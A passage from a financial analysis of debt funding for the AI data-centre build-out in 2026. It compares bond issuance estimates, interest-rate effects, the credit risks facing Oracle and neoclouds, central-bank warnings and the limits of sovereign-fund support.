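France Télécom's large, steady income from telephone customers protected its lenders better than its shareholders. Its net debt reached about €70 billion in 2002, and its credit rating fell to one step above junk. The French state, its majority owner, promised up to €9 billion in support, the company sold €15 billion of new shares in 2003, and its lenders got their money back. Its shares had meanwhile lost more than 90% of their value since their peak in 2000. The case shows that a strong company with a patient state owner can overpay badly and survive, but it is only a rough guide to data centres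 because most of the debt came from buying other companies, above all the mobile operator Orange, rather than from laying cable.

Credit ratings gave little warning of WorldCom's bankruptcy, the largest failure of the telecom bust. The company kept its investment-grade rating (BBB− or better) until May 2002 and went bankrupt that July. WorldCom is an extreme case because its accounts were fraudulent, but it is still a reason for caution about hyperscalers' ratings when S&P itself suspects that it can't see all their debt.

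### Microsoft and Oracle

Premise 3 is most convincing for Microsoft. Its free cash flow is still positive, it has the highest possible credit rating, and its software subscriptions bring in money that doesn't depend on AI labs. OpenAI supplied about 11% of Microsoft's revenue in the third quarter. If OpenAI stopped paying, Microsoft would have expensive spare capacity, but it could still pay its bills and might use some of the servers for its own products.

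Oracle's deficit is about as large as Amazon's, but its business is much smaller. Oracle plans $90–95 billion of capital spending in the year to May 2027. S&P forecasts a $42 billion deficit, which implies that Oracle's operations will bring in about $50 billion, including customers' advance payments. Amazon's operations brought in more than three times as much.

Oracle also depends more on one customer, OpenAI, which accounts for roughly half of its $638 billion backlog. If OpenAI couldn't pay, Oracle might be left with enormous leases it couldn't end, or have to find new tenants on worse terms, according to S&P's view as reported by PPC Land. S&P expects Oracle to suffer more than other hyperscalers in a downturn, because it uses less of its capacity itself and has less money to fall back on.

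S&P had expected Oracle to spend $60 billion in the year to May 2027, but admitted in July that it had underestimated how much the AI business would cost. Stanciuc (2026), in *Oracle is one notch above junk after S&P downgrade*, reports that some investors were pricing Oracle's debt closer to junk than S&P's rating implied. A downgrade to junk would affect about $117 billion of Oracle's bonds.

Oracle still has ways to avoid this. It sold $5 billion of convertible preferred stock in February and planned to sell another $20 billion of shares in 2026. It also now asks customers in new contracts to pay in advance. S&P thinks Oracle is firmly committed to keeping its investment-grade rating and expects its free cash flow to turn positive by fiscal 2029. New shareholders are therefore important to keeping Oracle solvent, and they would be the first to lose money if the plan failed.

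Neoclouds such as CoreWeave are even weaker. By October their bonds had fallen to what Jones calls "increasingly stressed levels". A hyperscaler's strong balance sheet helps a neocloud only as far as a contract or guarantee obliges the hyperscaler to pay, and even a good contract can end before the neocloud has repaid its loans.

Moody's expects most of the big technology companies to cope with more debt, but also expects more of the risk to move to the banks, private credit funds and other investors that finance data centres for them, 金融界 reports. If a state fund lends to a developer whose tenant is Microsoft, its loan is safe for as long as Microsoft's lease and any guarantee last. After that, repayment depends on what the building can earn.

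## Borrowing for data centres at high interest rates

Critics of the build-out think its weak point is its dependence on lenders. In their view, the hyperscalers now spend more than their operations bring in and have to borrow the difference, and borrowing has become expensive. High interest rates make data centres harder to afford and raise the return that each one must earn, which counts against premises 2 and 3. If lenders lost confidence altogether, some companies would run out of money with their buildings half finished.

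The critics are largely right about cash flow. Hyperscalers' capital spending now takes close to 100% of their operating cash flow, according to *Warsh says AI hyperscalers are part of why borrowing costs are up* (Roytburg, 2026). The US Federal Reserve found in November that strong cash flow had limited hyperscalers' need to issue debt until this year, according to *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026).

### Between $220 billion and $680 billion

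Published figures for AI borrowing in 2026 differ by a factor of three, mostly because they cover different borrowers. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had issued $220 billion of bonds by 1 September, twice as much as a year earlier, according to the Chinese financial news site CFi.CN (*AI巨头大规模发债推高全球债市收益率*, 2026). In *Who pays for the AI revolution?* (2026), Matt Brill, who manages investment-grade bonds at the asset manager Invesco, gives a breakdown from late November that adds up to $229 billion. He lists no new debt for Microsoft, so the $220 billion probably came from the other four companies.

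| Billions of dollars | Bonds in dollars | Bonds in other currencies | Total | Total as a share of planned 2026 capital spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 63 | 36 | 99 | 45% |
| Alphabet | 45 | 35 | 80 | 40% |
| Meta | 25 | None listed | 25 | 18% |
| Oracle | 25 | None listed | 25 | 27% (year to May 2027) |
| Microsoft | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

Without Oracle, the bonds come to $204 billion, or about 28% of what the four hyperscalers plan to spend in 2026, so cash from their operations still pays for most of the build-out. The true share funded by debt is higher, because developers also borrow to build data centres that the hyperscalers then rent.

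Most of this borrowing adds to the companies' debt rather than replacing old bonds. Roytburg says the five companies sold $121 billion of bonds in 2025. Adding this year's $229 billion brings the total to $350 billion. That is close to the growth in hyperscalers' debt since the end of 2024, which Brill puts at $365 billion.

*AI borrowing binge rattles US markets* (2026), an AFP report in The Straits Times, gives a much larger sum of about $500 billion for the whole technology sector in the first nine months of the year. The extra month accounts for little of the difference, since the big companies' total hardly rose between September and late November. The rest must come from other borrowers and other kinds of debt. Sina's *AI算力烧钱不止！六大科技巨头年内发债规模已达2440亿美元* (2026), for example, counts $244 billion by mid-July for six companies, including the chip maker Nvidia. EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt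 Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026) puts all investment-grade AI bonds at about $368 billion, and reports totals of $570–680 billion when analysts include riskier, high-yield debt.

The highest figure comes from the Fed, which counted more than $680 billion of debt for "advanced computing" by October, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*). The Bank of England expects hyperscalers alone, among which it counts SpaceX, to issue over $305 billion of bonds this year (Morningstar, 2026, *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat*).

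| Count | Borrowers | Period | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFi.CN | Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle | To 1 September | 220 |
| Brill | The same five companies | To late November | 229 |
| Sina | Six companies, including Nvidia | To mid-July | 244 |
| Bank of England | Hyperscalers, including Oracle and SpaceX | All of 2026 (forecast) | Over 305 |
| AFP | Technology sector | January to September | About 500 |
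| Federal Reserve | Borrowers for advanced computing | To October | Over 680 |

The two central banks measure AI's share of the bond market differently. The Fed puts advanced computing at about 31% of investment-grade borrowing by non-financial companies, while the Bank of England puts hyperscalers at about 8% of investment-grade issuance worldwide. Both figures can be right because the Bank of England counts fewer borrowers and compares them with a larger market.

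Goldman Sachs expects borrowing to reach $1.2 trillion in 2027, according to AFP. Brill expects the hyperscalers' free cash flow to be about minus $200 billion that year. If both forecasts are right, most of the $1.2 trillion would probably go to other companies, many of them weaker, even though the hyperscalers will also need money for dividends and maturing bonds.

### What borrowers pay

A bond's yield is the yearly return a buyer earns at its current price. Companies pay higher yields than the US government pays on its bonds, known as Treasuries, because a company is more likely to default. Investors call the difference the spread.

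The yield on 10-year Treasuries reached 5% in mid-September, when the Fed raised its short-term rate by a quarter point to 3.75–4%. The yield was above 5.3% in early October, the highest since 2002 according to AFP. The Fed then left its rate alone, and the 10-year yield fell to 4.94% by 30 October (EconoTimes, *U.S. Treasury Yields Fell as the Fed Held Rates Steady in October*, 2026). Strong jobs data helped push it back above 5% on 1 December (Once, *10-year Treasury yield pushes back above 5%*, 2026). The Fed decides again on 9 December, and Tiarsmith expects it to raise its rate again (*Bond Buyers Are Pulling the 10-Year Treasury Yield Lower*, 2026).

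| Borrower | Yield | Date |
|---|---|---|
| US government, 10 years | Above 5% | 1 December |
| US government, 30 years | Over 5.3% | By early October |
| Meta | Over 7% | By early October |
| SpaceX, 30 years | 7.3% | Early August |
| Oracle, long-dated notes | Near 7.8% | Early August |
| Riskier neoclouds | Over 9% | By early October |

The figures for Oracle and SpaceX come from a blog post, *Hyperscaler bond yields climb while Nvidia default insurance hits record* (Mark, 2026), and are less reliable than the others. They are market yields on existing bonds, so they show roughly what new debt would cost rather than what the companies pay on their old debt.

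The 7% interest rate that AFP reports for Meta is surprisingly high. Brill puts the average investment-grade spread at just under 0.8 percentage points, which would give a 30-year bond a yield of about 6.1%. AFP does not say which of Meta's borrowings carries the 7% rate. It may apply to very long bonds or to a data-centre project, and is unlikely to apply to all of Meta's debt.

### Why yields have risen

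In September, the Fed's chair, Kevin Warsh, attributed the rise in long-term yields to a stronger economy, the war with Iran, and borrowing by hyperscalers. He did not mention the US budget deficit, which Roytburg says is the explanation most bond investors give. The deficit is about $1.9 trillion this year, or 6% of GDP, according to *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (Robertson, 2026). Central banks have also stopped the bond purchases that used to hold yields down.

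The war raised oil prices, and with them the risk of inflation. Lenders want a higher yield when they expect inflation to reduce the value of their repayments. The 30-year Treasury yield rose from 4.61% the day before the war began to more than 5.3% over the next six months, according to Kiplinger's *AI Boom Pushes Bond Yields Higher*. But Robertson reports that inflation expectations stayed broadly steady, and that most of the increase was in real yields, the return above expected inflation. The war may still have contributed, because investors expect the Fed to raise its rate in response to higher prices.

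The economist Ed Yardeni makes the clearest case that AI borrowing affects interest rates. When companies issue many new bonds, they normally have to offer a wider spread over Treasuries. Yardeni argues that buyers wanted AI bonds so much that spreads barely widened, and Treasury yields had to rise instead to attract money back to the government. Economists call this crowding out, although they usually worry about governments crowding out companies. As evidence, he points out that private foreign investors made more net purchases of American corporate bonds than of Treasuries over the past year (Ma, 2026, *Wall Street used to worry that too much U.S. debt would crowd*).

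The bond manager PIMCO thinks this effect is overstated and attributes most of the rise to Iran and investors' expectations of the Fed. MSCI, a financial data company, notes that hyperscalers' spreads have widened to normal investment-grade levels. Their bonds used to trade almost like government debt but are now a poorer substitute for it. *Big Tech Debt and UST Yields* (ACEMAXX-ANALYTICS, 2026) reports that the newspaper column FT Alphaville also found that AI borrowing was not the main explanation. The Treasury market is still growing faster than the corporate bond market.

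The amounts support the sceptics, since the five companies' $229 billion is about 12% of the US deficit, and even the Fed's broad figure of $680 billion is only about 36%. But the deficit was already very large before yields rose, whereas AI borrowing has grown quickly, so AI could explain more of the rise in yields than of their overall level. The timing doesn't identify the cause either, because the war and the surge in AI bonds came in the same year. Warsh's claim that hyperscalers "partly" explain the rise is plausible, but nobody has shown how much of it they explain.

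The reason yields are high matters for judging the build-out. If the cause is fast economic growth, AI companies' customers probably have more to spend. If it is a war, yields may fall when the war ends. But if AI borrowing itself raises yields, each company's bond sale makes the next data centre more expensive. Matt King of the research firm Satori Insights expects real yields to keep rising "until they choke off the borrowing which has been driving them".

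If AI borrowing had raised yields, taxpayers would bear most of the cost. With a rise of a quarter of a percentage point, companies would pay an extra $1.25 billion a year on $500 billion of debt. The US government owes $40 trillion, so it would eventually pay an extra $100 billion a year as it replaced maturing bonds.

### From interest rates to data centres

The most direct cost is interest on new debt. Borrowing $500 billion costs $25 billion a year at 5% and $35 billion at 7%, a difference of $10 billion before tax and about $8 billion after. The pre-tax amount would be about 1.6% of the $644 billion in cash that the five largest cloud companies and CoreWeave generated in the year to June, and would cover only about five days of the four hyperscalers' spending.

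Even that comparison overstates the burden, because many other companies owe part of the $500 billion. But if companies borrow another $1.2 trillion in 2027, as Goldman Sachs forecasts, paying 7% interest instead of 5% would cost them an extra $34 billion a year, up from $10 billion.

Most large companies' bonds pay a fixed rate until they mature, so higher interest rates raise the cost of old debt only when a company has to replace it. Suppose a company owes $100 billion at 3%, a tenth of it matures every year, and new bonds cost 6%. Its annual interest bill is $0.3 billion higher after one year and $3 billion higher after ten. Long bonds therefore give a company years to adjust, while investors who hold the old bonds lose money straight away because the bonds' market value falls. But a company that sells 30-year bonds at 7% may still be paying 7% long after rates have come down.

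Higher rates also raise the return that each project must earn, even when a company pays for it with its own cash, because shareholders could now earn more elsewhere. The size of the increase depends heavily on why the company's borrowing has become more expensive. The company in the earlier example has a 9% cost of capital and gets 90% of its funding from shares and 10% from debt. If lenders become nervous about the company and charge one percentage point more, its cost of capital rises by less than 0.1 points. If Treasury yields rise by one point and both lenders and shareholders want a point more, its cost of capital rises by almost one point.

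Treasury yields are therefore a bigger threat to the hyperscalers than their own credit spreads. A rise of one percentage point in yields would make a data centre that earns 9.5% not worth building.

Higher rates should also lower share prices, because they make distant profits worth less today. Prices had not fallen by August, when Robertson reported record highs on strong company earnings. But 樊 reports that the extra return investors expect for holding shares instead of safe bonds is near the low end of its historical range, so even a small disappointment could lower prices. A company whose share price falls by a quarter must sell a third more new shares to raise the same amount. Alphabet could cope with that more easily than an AI lab.

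Lenders can also refuse to lend at any interest rate. A higher rate doesn't always compensate them for more risk, because it can make the borrower more likely to default. If a data centre earns 12% a year, charging its owner 20% brings default closer. A refusal can do far more damage than an expensive loan, because a data centre that has cost $6 billion and needs another $2 billion to finish earns nothing until someone provides the money.

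Lenders have become more selective but are still lending. American companies issued $1.9 trillion of bonds in the first eight months of 2026, almost 30% more than a year earlier. Brill reports that lenders now prefer completed projects to ones still under construction, and want stronger leases and more collateral. He is also holding money back because he expects AI bonds to get cheaper. If many investors do the same, borrowers will have to offer better terms to raise money now.

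### Bonds that outlast the chips

Long bonds protect a company from having to refinance at a bad moment, but they suit buildings much better than chips. Suppose a company sells $10 billion of 30-year bonds at 7% and buys servers that last six years. It pays $700 million a year in interest. When the servers wear out, it still owes the full $10 billion, plus $16.8 billion in interest over the remaining 24 years.

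This would be harmless if the servers earned enough and the company kept the money. If it spent the money and borrowed another $10 billion for each new set of servers, it would owe $50 billion after 24 years and have only one working set.

Lenders can avoid this by asking for repayment while the chips still work, which is why Brill's "faster amortization" is becoming more common. Repaying $10 billion over six years at 7% takes about $2.1 billion a year, three times the interest on the long bond. This lowers the lender's risk, but the borrower needs much more cash from the first year and has less time to wait for customers.

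Google issued a 100-year bond in February 2026, according to *Fed staff are more worried about stock prices than tech debt* (Ma, 2026). The bond will outlast every server and probably every data centre that Google owns today. But its buyers have a claim on the whole company, including the search engine, so their repayment does not depend on any particular chips. A lender to a company that owns little except chips is in a much worse position.

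### Oracle, neoclouds and private credit

High interest rates strain a neocloud's finances sooner than Amazon's because the neocloud has less spare income. Suppose a neocloud borrows $10 billion for chips, must repay the loan over six years, and has $2.3 billion a year left after running costs.

| Interest rate | Yearly payment | Left over | Fall in income it can survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $1.97 billion | $330 million | 14% |
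| 9% | $2.23 billion | $70 million | 3% |

At 9% interest, the neocloud could default if just one customer negotiated a small discount. The Bank of England has also warned that weaker borrowers face higher costs when they refinance, according to EconoTimes.

Oracle is much larger but also under strain. AFP puts its debt at $125 billion and reports that its cash reserves are shrinking every quarter. It also reports that a huge data-centre project in New Mexico may be late. If Oracle had to pay 7.8% on all its debt, it would owe almost $10 billion a year in interest, about a fifth of the roughly $50 billion its operations should bring in this financial year. That would be a significant expense, but Oracle could pay it, and interest would take many years to rise that far because Oracle's existing bonds have fixed rates.

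The greater danger is that lenders stop lending. S&P expects Oracle to spend $42 billion more than its operations bring in this year. Borrowing that sum at 7.8% would add about $3.3 billion to its interest bill, but if Oracle couldn't raise the money, it would have to stop building. Mark Malek, chief investment officer at Siebert Financial, told AFP that trouble with Oracle's debt "could trigger contagion" across AI finance.

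A hyperscaler's promise to pay rent helps data-centre developers borrow for construction. Lichtenberg reports that high-yield bond funds, life insurers and business development companies (investment companies that lend mostly to smaller firms) hold the parts of this debt that lose money first. According to 樊, the prices of business development companies have fallen, investors have taken out more than they have put in, and funds are still limiting withdrawals. Some of these lenders are therefore short of cash and may turn down even a sound data centre.

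The largest American bank groups also have close to $1 trillion of exposure to technology companies, data-centre developers, private credit vehicles and utilities. Much of that is unrelated to AI, such as ordinary loans to power companies, but through these borrowers, losses on data centres could reach lenders that never financed one directly.

### Warnings from central banks

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (26 November 2026) sets out the views of its Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the financial system. The Bank thinks the scale and breadth of AI financing have made the global system more vulnerable to setbacks, though it also says AI investment is supporting economic growth. The committee had warned in late September that the risk of a sharper fall in markets "persists", particularly if slower progress or adoption of AI led investors to expect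 lower earnings.

The Bank puts the hyperscalers' total potential exposure at just over $4 trillion, including leases, purchase commitments and guarantees as well as debt (EconoTimes, *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure*, 2026). This figure is not a forecast of losses. The committee is also worried that the financing is "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" (quoted in Faisal, *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress*, 2026). Joint ventures, and deals in which suppliers invest in their own customers, can make it hard to see who would bear a loss. The Bank is testing how private markets would cope with severe stress and plans to publish the full results in the second quarter of 2027.

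The Fed's November report included its first section on borrowing for data centres. When the Fed surveyed 23 people at banks, investment funds and other firms that autumn, 87% named AI as an important risk to the financial system, up from 50% in the spring. Some were thinking of AI-driven cyberattacks rather than debt. Michael Barr, a Fed governor, warned that hidden risks can make a sell-off worse because investors don't know who will lose money and may avoid everyone.

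Both central banks are judging whether the financial system could withstand a slump, and a sound investment can still fail that test. Their warnings are stronger evidence against premise 3, especially for weak borrowers, than against premise 2.

### Why revenue matters more than rates

Defenders of the hyperscalers can reply that interest is a small cost next to what AI might earn. The best supporting figures are Brill's, in which hyperscalers' debt grew by $365 billion while their yearly EBITDA grew by $323 billion. Interest on all the new debt at 7% would be about $26 billion a year, or 8% of the extra earnings. Brill also cites forecasts that EBITDA will grow by 30% a year from 2026 to 2029, which would more than double it.

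Paying 7% rather than 5% on $500 billion of debt adds $10 billion a year in interest, which looks small next to growth in cloud revenue. If half of AWS's new revenue is left as cash, as assumed earlier, AWS would need another $20 billion of revenue to cover all of the extra interest. At its present pace, it adds that much in less than five months. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, has called AI companies' borrowing "almost yield-agnostic" because they expect such high returns that "they don't really care what they're paying".

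Bessent was describing what the companies believe, and they may be wrong. The difference between 5% and 7% interest matters little to a borrower that will earn 30% on a data centre, but it matters a lot if the return is 9%. EBITDA also makes companies whose servers wear out quickly look more profitable than they are, because it excludes depreciation. Brill's forecast that free cash flow will turn positive again by 2029 depends on slower growth in capital spending, and Invesco may own bonds from the companies he discusses.

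Still, the reply is convincing for Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon as long as demand holds up. Raising a typical data centre's cost of capital from 8% to 10% does about as much harm as cutting its yearly cash flow by 8%, and a moderate fall in rental prices could easily do more.

The reply fails for companies with thin margins, such as the neocloud in the example, and for any company that must borrow to finish what it has started. It could also fail for the hyperscalers if high rates reduced their revenue. AI labs pay for part of their computing with investors' money, and investors have less reason to buy shares in a loss-making lab when a Treasury bond pays 5%. If the labs raised less, they would rent fewer servers. Hyperscalers would then lose revenue just as their lenders became more cautious, and each problem would worsen the other. Brill himself sees investment outpacing demand as the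 main risk to lenders.

### Whether state funds could replace the lenders

State funds could probably rescue a few companies if lenders withdrew, but they couldn't replace the bond market. If Goldman Sachs's figure of $1.2 trillion for 2027 is right and lenders withheld a quarter of it, companies would be $300 billion short. State-owned investors of all kinds, including public pension funds, spent $278 billion on deals across all sectors in 2025, so they would have to give up all other investments to fill the gap.

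Temasek plans to raise private credit from 2% to 5% of its portfolio, which at the portfolio's present size would add about $12 billion over five years. Even if all of it went to data centres, it would cover only 1% of a single year's forecast borrowing.

Norway's oil fund holds more than $500 billion in bonds, enough to matter to companies that need to borrow. But after a crash in AI shares, its rules would require it to sell bonds and buy shares to return to its target of 70% in shares. This would help support share prices, but most of the money would go to other shareholders rather than to the companies, and the fund would be selling debt just when companies were looking for lenders.

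Sovereign wealth funds could more realistically finance a single company. Oracle's $42 billion shortfall is about one and a half times what state-owned investors put into AI and data centres in 2025, but several large funds could cover it together if they chose to. Buying new shares would help Oracle more than lending to it, because loans would add to its debt.

The funds would want good terms, though. When Abu Dhabi invested in Citigroup in 2007, it collected 11% a year, which is more than Oracle or even most neoclouds seem to pay now. Raising money at that rate can keep a company in business while it finishes a data centre, but it makes building another harder to justify.
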